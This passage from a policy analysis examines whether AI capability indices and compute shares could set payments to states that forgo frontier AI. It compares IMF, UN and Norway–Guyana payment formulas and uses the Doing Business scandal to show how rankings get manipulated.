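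The other assumption, that all 34 countries have the same chance, is plainly false, and without it the data support far fewer conclusions. If every country had a 2% chance, the probability of seeing no success would be 50%. It would also be 50% if one country had a 50% chance and the other 33 had none. The record can't distinguish these cases or show which country is the strong one in the second, yet a payment formula would have to treat the two cases very differently.

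### Turning scores into probabilities

An analyst could answer that the scores are meant to distinguish among the 34 countries ranked below the top two. The crudest way to use them is to read a score of 27 as a 27% chance of reaching the frontier. On that reading, between one and two of the eight countries ranked third to tenth in Stanford's 2023 list would be expected to succeed, and the probability that none would was about 14%, which is low but not absurd. Including the other 26 countries would lower it further. If each of the eight had instead been given a 10% chance, the probability of no successes would have been 43%, and the evidence so far gives no grounds for objecting to the 10% estimate.

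Three years of results cannot establish calibration, because telling a 5% chance from a 10% chance with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 150 independent cases, and Stanford's list has 36 countries. Using 10% instead of 5% would double the payment.

The more sophisticated approach is a logistic regression, a method that fits a curve giving the probability of success at each score:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (score − m)))

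The fitting procedure chooses the midpoint m, the score at which the chance is 50%, and the steepness b to make the observed results as probable as possible. It fails here because every success scored higher than every failure, which statisticians call complete separation. China, the lower of the two successes, scored 40.17, and the United Kingdom, the highest of the failures, scored 27.21. With a midpoint of 33.69, halfway between the two, a steeper curve always fits better because it pushes the successes' probabilities towards 100% and the failures' towards zero. The best fit is infinitely steep, so the software either reports an error or stops at an arbitrary point with very large margins of error.

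| Steepness b | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 79% | 21% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.0014% |

Each row fits the record better than the one above it. With the same invented $100 billion, the United Kingdom's price would fall from $21 billion to $3.8 billion and then to $150 million. It would go from about twice France's price to over a hundred times France's.

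A statistician can get a finite estimate by penalising steep curves or adding a prior, but that choice then determines how steep the curve is. The payment would therefore depend on a technical setting whose importance few finance ministers would recognise. The curve's midpoint is almost as unconstrained, because the record contains no evidence about scores between 27 and 40.

Counting France as a success would remove the separation and let the regression give a finite estimate, because the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates scored higher than France without reaching the frontier. But the regression would also give all three better odds than France, the only one of the four with a home-grown model that came close. A negotiator who trusted those odds would be rewarding the other three countries for France's achievement.

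Adding more years of data doesn't help much, either. Counting each country once per year from 2017 to 2025 would give 324 cases, but China in 2024 and China in 2025 are mostly the same case observed twice. The larger count would shrink the margins of error without adding much evidence.

### Share of computing capacity

A country's share of AI computing capacity is the obvious single, direct measure to compare with a composite index. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries. The same two countries lead the indices, but the gap between them is much wider in computing capacity. China has about 14% of the American capacity, while its Stanford score for 2023 was 57% of the American one.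 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count of large machines, put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

Computing capacity is measured in physical units, and a sceptical government can check it against customs records. But it overstates how far behind China is. Chinese laboratories have one-seventh of the American capacity but are only about six and a half months behind. One reason is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers it a key factor. Another reason is that Chinese companies also use chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a fifth of their computing power in foreign data centres, and about a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. Much of it is in Southeast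 Asia, so a payment based on location would reward governments there for capacity that Chinese laboratories use. Estimates of capacity also depend on definitions. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one, more than double what Epoch AI's shares imply.

### What the indices get right

The Stanford and Tortoise indices both rank the United States first and China second, which matches their order at the AI frontier. A random ranking of Stanford's 36 countries would have had a one in 630 chance of putting these two on top, in either order. Campello and colleagues showed that no reasonable change to Tortoise's weights alters which countries lead.

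This is not only because Stanford counts models among its indicators. Notable and foundation models together make up 4.9% of the score, so removing them and giving their weight to the other indicators could not move any country up or down by more than 4.9 points. China was 13 points ahead of the United Kingdom, so it would have stayed second, and the United States would have stayed first.

Simpler lists would also pick out the United States and China, which have the two largest economies and the most computing capacity, and which already released the most notable models in 2023. The index would be more useful than these lists only if it added information about lower-ranked countries.

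High scores might go with frontier models over a longer period, since three years is a short time for research, education and a software industry to produce them. Fattorini and colleagues report that China was ahead of the United States in Stanford's series until 2018. No Chinese general-purpose model was known to rival the best at that time, but by 2025 several were within months of it. On this reading, the broad measures reflected a capacity that took years to produce competitive models. However, this is only one country, and the Stanford team calculated the early scores in retrospect.

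The upper limit of 8.4% also rises over longer periods. If it covers three years and the chance stays the same each year, the limit for ten years is about 25%. An agreement meant to last for decades would have to account for the chance over that whole time, and the record so far rules out very little over such a long period.

Announced data centres point the same way. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists projects of a gigawatt or more in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe:

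- 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates
- 5 in India
- 4 in South Korea
- 3.6 in Canada
- 3.5 in Saudi Arabia
- 2.5 in Brazil

The total is almost 24 gigawatts, compared with 29.6 gigawatts for all the world's AI data centres at present, according to Stanford HAI. The first four countries on the list were in the 2023 top ten of Stanford, Tortoise or both. So the indices may have been a better guide to where investors would want to build than to who would soon train a leading model.

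It is less clear whether those projects will raise the host countries' own odds of reaching the frontier. Europe 2031 acknowledges that they are less certain to be finished than projects in the United States or Europe. The chips may also be owned by foreign companies and rented by foreign developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that trained American models would raise the Emirates' standing in any index that counted data centres, while adding to the United States' odds of reaching the frontier.

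## Formulas and baselines used in earlier international payments

The record of frontier models is not enough to determine whether a country's chance of reaching the frontier is 2% or 8%, so governments would have to negotiate any odds they wrote into an agreement. They have negotiated similar figures before. The IMF uses a formula as a guide to its members' votes and contributions, and the United Nations uses one to divide its costs. Norway paid Guyana according to an estimate of how much forest Guyana would otherwise have cleared. Norway's payments come closest to a price of restraint, because they rewarded Guyana for not clearing forest.

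### The IMF's quota formula

According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026), every member has a quota that sets how much it must contribute and, together with a basic allotment, how many votes it has. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share when the IMF issues special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's own reserve asset.

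IMF members agreed on the current quota formula in 2008. It has four variables, each expressed as a country's share of the world total. The main weights below come from Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary on the quota dispute. The IMF splits the weight on gross domestic product (GDP) 60 to 40 between two ways of measuring it.

| Variable | What it measures | Effective weight |
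|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | Size of the economy, three-year average | 30% |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | The same, adjusted for differences in prices | 20% |
| Openness | Current payments to and from other countries, five-year average | 30% |
| Variability | How much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate | 15% |
| Reserves | Foreign exchange, gold and claims on the IMF | 5% |

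The formula raises the weighted average to a power slightly below one:

calculated quota share = (weighted average of the variables)^0.95

The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's weighted average is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large. IMF staff then rescale the results so that the shares add up to 100%. In a data update, the IMF's *Quota Formula* also tested an exponent of 0.925, which would cut the ratio to about 134. It also tested versions that dropped variability or gave more weight to GDP, so governments could see how far each change would move their shares.

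Shares of a world total avoid a weakness of min-max normalisation. A country with twice another's GDP has twice its share, however far ahead the leader is, and adding a country with almost no economy barely changes the other countries' shares.

The weights result from political agreement, and the test for a good formula is also partly political. Under the IMF's principles, a formula should be simple, statistically feasible and consistent with the several uses of quotas, and should "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership". Members can therefore object to a formula because they dislike the shares it gives them. According to a G20 note, members have changed the formula only three times since the IMF began.

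### How far the IMF follows its formula

The IMF's quota formula produces calculated shares, but members negotiate the actual ones. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, members last set the actual shares in a review that ended in 2010, and these no longer match the calculated shares. China has 6.4% of quotas. If members followed the formula in full, its voting share would come close to the 15% that gives a country a veto over the IMF's most important decisions, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. The paper calls this change politically unfeasible because it would undermine the American veto.

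In their latest completed review, IMF members could not agree on new quota shares, so in December 2023 they approved a 50% increase in every quota, which would leave shares unchanged. Total quotas would rise from about 476 billion SDRs to about 715 billion (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Before the vote, Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury secretary, defended this approach as the only option without a new formula that "avoids arbitrarily picking winners and losers" (GlobalCapital, *West keeping grip on IMF risks global 'fragmentation'*). The United States also offered a third African seat on the executive board and a fifth deputy managing director, which would have given developing countries more of a say without changing the formula.

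Even the equal increase has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas consent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States holds 17.43%, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it. The IMF has moved the deadline for consent from 15 November 2024 to 15 November 2026. A month before that date, the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

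Work on a new formula is also behind schedule. The IMF called a change in shares urgent and asked for possible approaches by June 2025. *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that campaigns for IMF reform, describes how ministers postponed this work until spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The IMF published those principles in April 2026. Under them, formulas should continue to guide quota shares "in conjunction with other considerations deemed relevant by the membership". The principles also protect the poorest members' shares and rule out "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review, without defining the phrase.

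The United States and China both now want to replace the formula. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that any change in shares should be based on a new formula. Pogled.info reports that China's central bank governor called for firm deadlines and an immediate revision. Neither position indicates which weights both governments could accept. They may well want a new formula for opposite reasons, since the current one would give China more votes and the United States fewer.

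### The United Nations scale of assessments

The United Nations follows its formula much more closely. The General Assembly decides every three years what percentage of the regular budget each member owes, on the principle that members should pay according to their capacity (Onmanorama, 2026).

The calculation starts with each country's gross national income, converted into US dollars. The UN General Assembly uses averages over three-year and six-year periods, which soften the effect of one unusual year. It then makes an allowance for foreign debt and gives a discount to countries whose income per head is below the average for all members:

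discount = 80% × (average income per head − country's income per head) ÷ average income per head

A country with half the average income per head has its national income reduced by 40% for this purpose, and one with a quarter of the average gets a 60% reduction. Countries above the average receive no discount and cover the cost of the others' discounts. The General Assembly then sets each member's minimum share of the budget at 0.001% and its maximum at 22%, or 0.01% for countries on the UN's list of least developed countries.

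The rates for 2025 to 2027 show the effect of these limits.

| Member | Share of the regular budget | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | The ceiling |
| China | 20.0% | The calculation |
| Japan | 6.9% | The calculation |
| Germany | 5.7% | The calculation |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | The calculation |
| France | 3.9% | The calculation |
| Bangladesh | 0.01% | The cap for least developed countries |
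| Belize | 0.001% | The floor |

The first four pay more than half of the budget. Bangladesh, with about 170 million people, pays the same rate as Albania, which has fewer than three million.

The ceiling on a member's share of the UN regular budget is the clearest example of a political bargain in the formula. The General Assembly lowered it from 25% to 22% at the end of 2000, after the US Congress had made repayment of American arrears conditional on a lower rate. The United States is the only member whose rate the ceiling reduces, and the other members make up the difference.

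The UN's 2025–27 scale uses the same methodology as every scale since 2001–03, according to a UN report on peacekeeping costs. Under that methodology, China's rate rose from about 1.5% in 2001 to 20% because its economy grew. China's share of IMF quotas has changed far less, mainly because new income data directly affect the UN's rates but only inform the next negotiation at the IMF.

The UN also leaves less of the calculation to politicians. Its Committee on Contributions, a body of technical experts, prepares the scale from income data that must be reliable, verifiable and comparable. The committee still has to use judgement. For the current scale, it replaced the market exchange rates of Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela with price-adjusted ones because the market rates would have distorted their incomes. Unlike Stanford's rule for filling gaps, this exception lists the countries it affects,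 so any member can see who benefits.

The UN General Assembly usually adopts budget decisions by consensus, but its *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) passed by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. In the resolution, members concede that the method could be improved and ask the committee to review it in time for the assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027. They have made similar concessions before and then kept the method, probably because any change that lowers one country's rate raises another's.

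The UN also uses its regular budget rates to divide its separate peacekeeping budget, raising them for the five permanent members of the Security Council and lowering them for poorer countries. States kept the underlying measurement and negotiated these adjustments separately.

### Norway's payments to Guyana

Unlike the IMF and the UN, Norway and Guyana had to estimate what a country would have done in other circumstances. On 9 November 2009 they signed a memorandum under which Norway would pay Guyana for keeping its forests standing, as part of an approach called REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* describes it as a five-year agreement worth $250 million. The Governments of Guyana and Norway's *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway*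 gives the details.

Payment depended on the annual deforestation rate, the percentage of the forest lost in a year. The two governments agreed on a reference level, an estimate of what the rate would have been without a deal. Norway paid for the difference between that level and the measured rate.

Guyana had hardly any deforestation to reduce, with a historical rate of about 0.02% a year. The governments therefore combined Guyana's average with a rate drawn from other countries, as Forest Trends' *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm* describes. They first set the baseline at 0.45% and lowered it in 2011 to 0.275%, still almost 14 times Guyana's historical rate. If the two components counted equally in the 0.275% figure, the rate for other countries must have been about 0.53%.

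There is a serious argument for using other countries' deforestation rates to set a baseline. A baseline taken only from a country's own past pays the countries that cleared the most forest and gives nothing to those that cleared little, which gives the second group a financial incentive to start clearing. Guyana had the land and the commercial reasons to clear more than it did, and its low past rate was a poor guide to how much it would clear as roads and mines expanded. A state that has never tried to reach the AI frontier, but would have a good chance if it did, could make the same argument.

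The size of the payment nevertheless depended almost entirely on the choice of baseline. The table applies three baselines to the same result, the 0.056% of its forest that Guyana lost in 2010.

| Baseline | Where it comes from | Reduction that Norway would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | The original agreement | 0.394 percentage points |
| 0.275% | The 2011 revision | 0.219 percentage points |
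| 0.02% | Guyana's own history | None, because deforestation rose |

The 2011 revision cut the credited reduction by 44%, although nothing had changed in the forest. Guyana would have earned nothing for the same year if the baseline had been its own record.

### The criticism and the 2011 revision

Critics argued that the level was so far above Guyana's real rate that success was all but guaranteed while ordinary logging and mining went on. They added that a high level also suited Norway, because its government could claim that its money had prevented more emissions. Negotiators may therefore be wrong to assume that a payer will argue for a low baseline. A payer normally has a reason to do so, because it pays less, but one that wants to show results to voters or other governments may be happy with a high baseline.

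The two governments accepted part of the criticism. According to the revised concept note, as quoted in the Guyanese newspaper Kaieteur News (2011), the reference level alone would have made Guyana "eligible for significant payments even if it were to increase its deforestation". For example, if deforestation had risen from 0.056% to 0.1%, the gap to the reference level would have shrunk only from 0.219 to 0.175 percentage points, so Guyana would have kept 80% of its payment after nearly doubling its deforestation rate.

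The revised terms therefore added a second baseline. Norway would reduce the payment gradually once deforestation exceeded the 2010 rate of 0.056%, and stop it at 0.1%. Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) quotes Per Fredrik Pharo of Norway's climate and forest initiative as saying that at 0.1% "nothing is due to Guyana". The reference level still determined how much Guyana could earn, but Guyana would lose some or all of that money if deforestation rose above the 2010 rate. In effect, Norway had agreed to pay Guyana to hold deforestation about where it was, and the reference level made the payment large enough for that purpose.

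The partners also defended the original design. Forest Trends quotes one representative as saying that they had included clauses letting them revise the agreement as they learned more. The 2009 memorandum had treated the reference level as provisional because the Governments of Guyana and Norway expected a future UN climate arrangement to set reference levels, or a method for setting them. The Government of Guyana's *Explanatory Note* says that the early payments relied on "highly conservative" proxies because the country could not yet monitor its forests well. From 2013, better monitoring allowed Guyana to measure performance against a reference level that the UN climate body later assessed and accepted.

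That reply addresses the complaint about measurement better than the complaint about the baseline. Cautious proxies can avoid overstating Guyana's performance in a given year, but they do not show that it would otherwise have cleared 0.275% of its forest. The governments have kept revising the estimate, and Guyana submitted another reference level to the UN in December 2024.

### What Norway paid

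Norway had approved $115 million for Guyana by the end of 2012, according to *Why is Norway paying Guyana for REDD?* (2013) on REDD-Monitor, a critical blog that doubted whether Guyana was meeting its obligations. Norway paid after outside firms had checked the results. Rainforest Alliance audited progress on the agreed conditions, and Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification company, audited the deforestation rate.

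The final total was about 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner, according to Norway's climate and forest initiative, NICFI. Norway had pledged up to the same amount to the fund that handled most of the money, in an agreement with the World Bank as the fund's trustee. This suggests that the total was a political commitment and that the formula mainly controlled when Norway released the money. Norway's parliament still had to approve the money.

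Some of the money did not depend on what happened to the forest. The agreement had a separate component for better management of the forest sector, which third parties judged against agreed milestones, and Guyana says that some payments were not based on performance. The two governments could adjust these parts when the formula produced an awkward result.

The effect of Norway's payments to Guyana is still disputed, despite annual measurements and a clear end date. Mongabay reports a finding that deforestation in Guyana rose sharply after the payments stopped, which would suggest that they had been limiting it. The Guyanese government rejects the finding.

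### What the cases have in common

All three calculations use quantities that governments or auditors measure, such as national income, trade and forest area. None includes a survey of executives or a count of social media posts. The inputs can still be biased, since exchange rates can distort income and forest maps depend on what counts as a forest. But each input measures something definable, so a government can send its own statisticians to check a disputed figure. Governments could check figures for computing capacity in the same way, but not the perception surveys in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index.

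National income also has a check against exaggeration that an AI score would lack. A country that overstated its economy would strengthen its claim to IMF votes but would also owe more to the United Nations. If payments rose with an AI score, a country would only gain from a higher score, and gains of that kind contributed to the end of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking.

In each case, governments also limited the result. The UN has a ceiling and a floor, Guyana would lose all payment if its deforestation rate reached 0.1%, and the IMF restricts how much any share can change at once. Much of the bargaining is over these limits because they are easier to argue about than weights. A minister can tell a parliament that the country will never pay more than 22%, but would find it harder to explain why openness counts for 30% and not 25%.

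Finally, each arrangement allows for revision. The UN recalculates its rates every three years by applying an established method to new data. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, but a review can end without changing any shares. Norway and Guyana changed the reference level within two years of signing. Regular recalculation has worked best where members had already agreed on the method and each round required only new figures, and worst at the IMF, where members must decide again in each round who should gain.

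### Why frontier AI is harder to price

If negotiators copied Guyana's reference level, they would average a state's own record with the rate for other countries. On the strict count used earlier, two of Stanford's 36 countries have reached the frontier, or 5.6%. A country that has never done so would get the average of zero and 5.6%, which is 2.8%. At the invented value of $100 billion, that is $2.8 billion for the United Kingdom and the same for Finland. All 34 countries that have not reached the frontier would get this figure, despite their very different prospects. Guyana's level was also a blunt average, but it could draw on deforestation rates from many countries where some clearing happened every year. Frontier AI has only two successes, both in countries far larger than almost all the others.

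An agreement that pays a state to give up frontier AI would be harder to correct once in force than Norway's forest agreement with Guyana. Guyana kept losing some forest while Norway was paying it, so each year brought a new measurement of the rate of loss. When the reference level turned out to be too generous, the governments could add a rule that cut the payment if the measured rate rose. A state that keeps its promise to give up frontier AI will have no frontier models in any year. A country with a 1% chance of reaching the frontier and one with a 90% chance would therefore have identical records of compliance, so monitoring could reveal cheating but not an excessive payment.

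An agreement to stop an AI programme also offers no partial results to measure. Deforestation is measured in hectares, so Norway could reduce its payments slightly if clearing rose a little. Reaching the frontier is closer to a single event, and the most useful evidence about a state's chances would come from letting it try, which the agreement forbids. Evidence from after the payments end would come too late to correct them, and by then the state would have different chips, staff and rivals than when it stopped its programme.

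The sums would also be much larger. Norway could accept a generous baseline because it was the only payer and the total was capped at 1.5 billion kroner. If several governments paid for restraint in AI, each payer would have a reason to ask why a rival's odds of reaching the frontier were set so high, and a state that had accepted a low figure would ask the same about its neighbour.

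## What happens to an index when states gain from a high score

No payments yet depend on an AI index, so the best evidence on whether a score stays reliable when states gain from a high one comes from an older ranking, the World Bank's Doing Business report. The Bank published it for 17 years and ranked 190 countries by how easily small companies could operate in them. No treaty tied payments to a country's rank, but governments still cared because China and other countries used the ranking to attract foreign investors, as Crutsinger and Kurtenbach (2021) explain in *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*. The official who ran the division responsible for the report from 2012 to 2016 wrote in The Japan Times (2021) that countries had always lobbied over their positions, but denied ever giving in.

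The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), reports that the Doing Business ranking had 41 indicators, used about 490,000 data points a year and was produced by about 60 staff and consultants.

### China in the 2018 edition

After staff reported irregularities in two editions, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how they happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what the firm learned from 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

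In 2017 the Bank was asking its member states for more capital and expected China to play a key role. Chinese officials had been complaining since May that their rank of 78th did not reflect their reforms. In October the Doing Business team finished the next edition with China in 85th place. China's score had improved, but those of the countries around it had improved more. The Bank's leaders then considered three ways to raise China's rank:

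1. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
2. The team considered scoring China on the better of its two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average. It dropped the idea because the same rule would have raised other countries too.
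3. A few team leaders looked for individual data points that someone could reasonably question. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

The third method added nearly one point to China's score and put it back in 78th place. That was enough to move China seven places because countries in the middle had similar scores, as they do in the AI indices.

The team leaders changed scores that rested on judgement calls, where an outsider would find it hardest to prove an error. One of the three changes concerned a Chinese law on which experts disagreed. No other country had a similar law, so the change affected no other country's score. AI indices also depend on judgement calls. Stanford's team, for example, searches the web to decide whether a country has a national AI strategy.

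### Three more countries in the 2020 edition

A draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2020 report ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then directing it, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. When a check showed that Jordan's data were correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It also changed the score of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points because Djankov doubted three of its reforms, although the team had confirmed most of the country's data.

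The Bank published corrections in December 2020. The table shows the main effects, as reported by the Taipei Times (2020).

| Country | Edition | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Most improved country | Not the most improved |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Outside the ten most improved | Among the ten most improved |

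Saudi Arabia had also bought advice from the Bank, some of it on matters that Doing Business scored, and first place would have suggested that the advice worked. Machen and colleagues warn that such services can look like a scheme in which countries pay for higher rankings.

They do not accuse any government of misconduct in these cases. The Bank's own staff changed the data, and they changed China's while the Bank needed China's support. A state can therefore benefit from a false score without falsifying anything itself, if the publisher wants something from that state.

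### The replies and the end of the report

Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered an illegitimate change. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report, but emails and building records contradicted him. He defended his decision on Azerbaijan.

Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). Shalal and Lawder report that she denied pressing staff to change China's rank and rejected any link to the Bank's request for capital. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the law firm's report "a hatchet job", according to Rappler. The IMF's board decided the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role. The US Treasury thought the report raised legitimate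 concerns but saw no basis for replacing her without more direct evidence.

The evidence that staff changed data is stronger than the evidence about who told them to. The World Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the team, nine of whom reported pressure to manipulate data. Eight of those nine said they had done so. The auditors also found 112 changes the team had made to three editions after the Bank's internal review. None of the changes had documented approval from senior managers. The nine changes that lacked a sufficiently documented reason were the irregularities staff had reported.

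At the end of 2020 the Bank still intended to publish another edition (World Bank, 2020). On 16 September 2021 it released the law firm's report and discontinued Doing Business (World Bank, 2021). A treaty signed in 2017 that based payments on this ranking would have lost its source of data within four years.

### How governments respond to rankings

*Politics by Number* (2015), by the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, examines why governments react to grades that do not bind them, using the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Kelley and Simmons compared when countries made trafficking a crime with when the report began to cover them. Countries were more likely to pass such a law once they were in the report, and also when they were on its watch list. However, countries with the lowest grade can lose American aid,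 so embarrassment was not the only pressure.

In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi studied the Doing Business ranking using press coverage, records of regulatory change, an experiment with American portfolio managers and a case study of India. They found that states responded to being ranked in public and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to rank higher. India ran a campaign across several ministries for years and began ranking its own states. An opinion article on the Cato Institute's site credits the ranking with 1,940 reforms since 2005, although governments would probably have made some of them anyway.

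Governments have begun to treat AI rankings in the same way. Turkey's national AI strategy for 2021 to 2025 included a target of ranking in the top 20 of international AI indices. Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025) reports that Priyank Kharge, a minister in the Indian state of Karnataka, announced on social media in December 2025 that India had climbed four places to third in Stanford's ranking. He called his state a key contributor and listed its funds for new companies. The size of India's rise depends on Stanford's revised method.

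Neither example involves false data. A government that wants a higher score can falsify data, as the Bank's staff did, but it can also improve the indicators that are easy to change or build real capacity.

### Indicators that cost little to move

Publishing a national AI strategy is the clearest case, because it adds 4.4 points under Stanford's 2024 method. That is almost half of the 9-point gap between third and tenth place in 2023. A country that tied with Singapore in tenth place and had no strategy would have drawn level with France in sixth by publishing one.

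A country can make this gain only once, with its first strategy. When every country has a strategy, the highest and lowest values are the same and the min-max formula divides by zero, so Stanford would have to drop the indicator or score it differently.

Several other indicators are also easy to raise. The table shows the most each could add to a country's score under the 2024 weights.

| Indicator | Most it can add (points) | A cheap way to raise it |
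|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 4.4 | Publish a document |
| AI laws passed | 4.4 | Split one law into several |
| Mentions of AI in parliament | 2.6 | Hold more debates |
| Number of AI degree courses in English | 2.6 | Relabel or translate existing courses |
| Share of AI degree courses in English | 3.1 | The same |
| AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 2.9 | Have public bodies post their code there |
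| Stars, or "likes", for those projects | 3.3 | Ask people to click |
| Volume and tone of social media posts on AI | 5.7 | Pay for a publicity campaign |

Together these indicators make up 29% of the score, compared with 17% for models and supercomputers in 2023. A small country could not collect all 29 points, because most of the indicators are scored relative to the leading country and it would struggle to match India on GitHub projects or Britain on parliamentary debates. But even a fraction of the points can be worth pursuing. If the leader passed five AI laws in a year, each law would add about 0.9 points to a country's score, as much as 15 notable models.

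Suppose a treaty used the crude rule from earlier, in which a score of 27 means a 27% chance of reaching the frontier, and success is worth $100 billion. Each point would then be worth $1 billion. A strategy document that adds 4.4 points would be worth $4.4 billion, and a few consultants could write it for a tiny fraction of that.

An auditor could not call any of this fraud, because the strategy, laws and courses would all exist. Governments can also get help with their scores from the index's publisher. After the 2018 edition of Doing Business, the World Bank's leaders worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects meant to improve China's results.

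Stanford's 2025 release has fewer indicators, so the exact gains will have changed. Other indices share this weakness to different degrees, depending on how heavily they weight government strategy.

### Building capacity in order to be paid

Fattorini and colleagues expect governments to improve their standing through policies that strengthen their AI sectors. The publisher of a ranking would welcome this, but it is a problem in an agreement that pays states to hold back. A state would gain by building a bigger data centre before it signed, because the data centre would improve its odds of reaching the frontier and give it a claim to a larger payment.

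Under the price formula, p × V, extra capacity pays for itself when

V × increase in p > cost of the capacity

Suppose V is $100 billion and a new data centre would raise a state's odds of reaching the frontier from 2% to 7%. The state's payment would rise by $5 billion. If the data centre cost $3 billion after subtracting rent from permitted work, the state would make $2 billion by building it and then promising not to use it for frontier AI.

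Even without an agreement, a state that valued success at $100 billion would have reason to build, because the extra five percentage points would be worth $5 billion to it. An accurate price distorts the decisions of states that value success less than the formula assumes. If a state's own V is only $20 billion, the extra odds are worth $1 billion to it, so it would not spend $3 billion on them unless an agreement paid for them at the higher rate. A cautious finance ministry might also refuse to gamble on a 7% chance of success but accept a certain payment.

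The other parties would then pay more and be less safe. If the state later left the agreement, it would start closer to the frontier, with more chips and trained staff. In Gan's scenario, for example, growing chip stocks halved the follower's catch-up time during a pause.

If payments were based on index scores instead of the odds of reaching the frontier, some of the spending would cancel out. Scores depend on what other countries have, so two rivals that each spent $3 billion could end up about where they started relative to each other, though they would have more chips between them.

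It would be hard to prove that a state had built a data centre solely to get paid for restraint. India launched its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with $1.25 billion and a plan for more than 10,000 AI chips, when nobody was offering such payments. A government that announced the same programme during negotiations could give the same reasons as India, and they might be true. The incentive to build for a higher score would be strongest between the first serious talk of payments and the date on which negotiators fixed the scores.

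### When a high score costs money

A state would instead want to look weak if its score determined what it had to pay or give up. An agreement might require states with more capacity to contribute more to a shared fund, accept more inspections or shut down more chips.

It can be easier for a state to look weak than to look strong, because it often only has to withhold information. A government could ask its laboratories to leave their supercomputers off the voluntary Top500 list. In Stanford's 2023 scores, a country with 80% of the leader's recorded capacity would have got about 5 points from the supercomputer indicator. It would have lost nearly all of them by keeping its machines off the list, whether Stanford recorded its capacity as zero or as the median of the other countries. Companies could also hold back research papers, rent chips abroad or delay releasing a model until after the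 assessment.

A treaty that used the same score to pay states and to set their obligations would partly offset these incentives, much as higher national income raises both a country's claim to IMF votes and its bill at the United Nations. The two effects would rarely balance exactly. A state that expected an extra five points to bring $5 billion in payments and $1 billion in costs would still exaggerate its capacity, and one that expected the reverse would hide some of it.

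### Public data and outside publishers

The AI indices have some protection that Doing Business lacked. The World Bank's owners are the states it ranked, and it was asking them for money in 2017. Stanford's data come from many separate sources, including Epoch AI for models and Quid for investment, so a government would have to mislead several organisations to change its score by much. Stanford also publishes its weights, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Machen and colleagues thought openness would have helped the Bank too, and suggested that it let outside researchers check the underlying data after each edition and have an independent body audit the rankings regularly.

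Openness works better against false arithmetic than against false data, because anyone who recalculated China's score from the altered data would have got the published result. The 2018 edition of *Doing Business* came out in October 2017, but the irregularities came to light only when staff reported them internally in June 2020. Many staff had kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already expressed concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

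Outside publishers also have their own interests. Oxford Insights both advises governments on AI and ranks them, which resembles the conflict investigators found at the World Bank. There is no sign that it has changed a score for a client. But its clients have never stood to gain or lose billions of dollars from their scores, and a consultancy or university team would have far fewer staff and lawyers than the Bank to resist a government that did.

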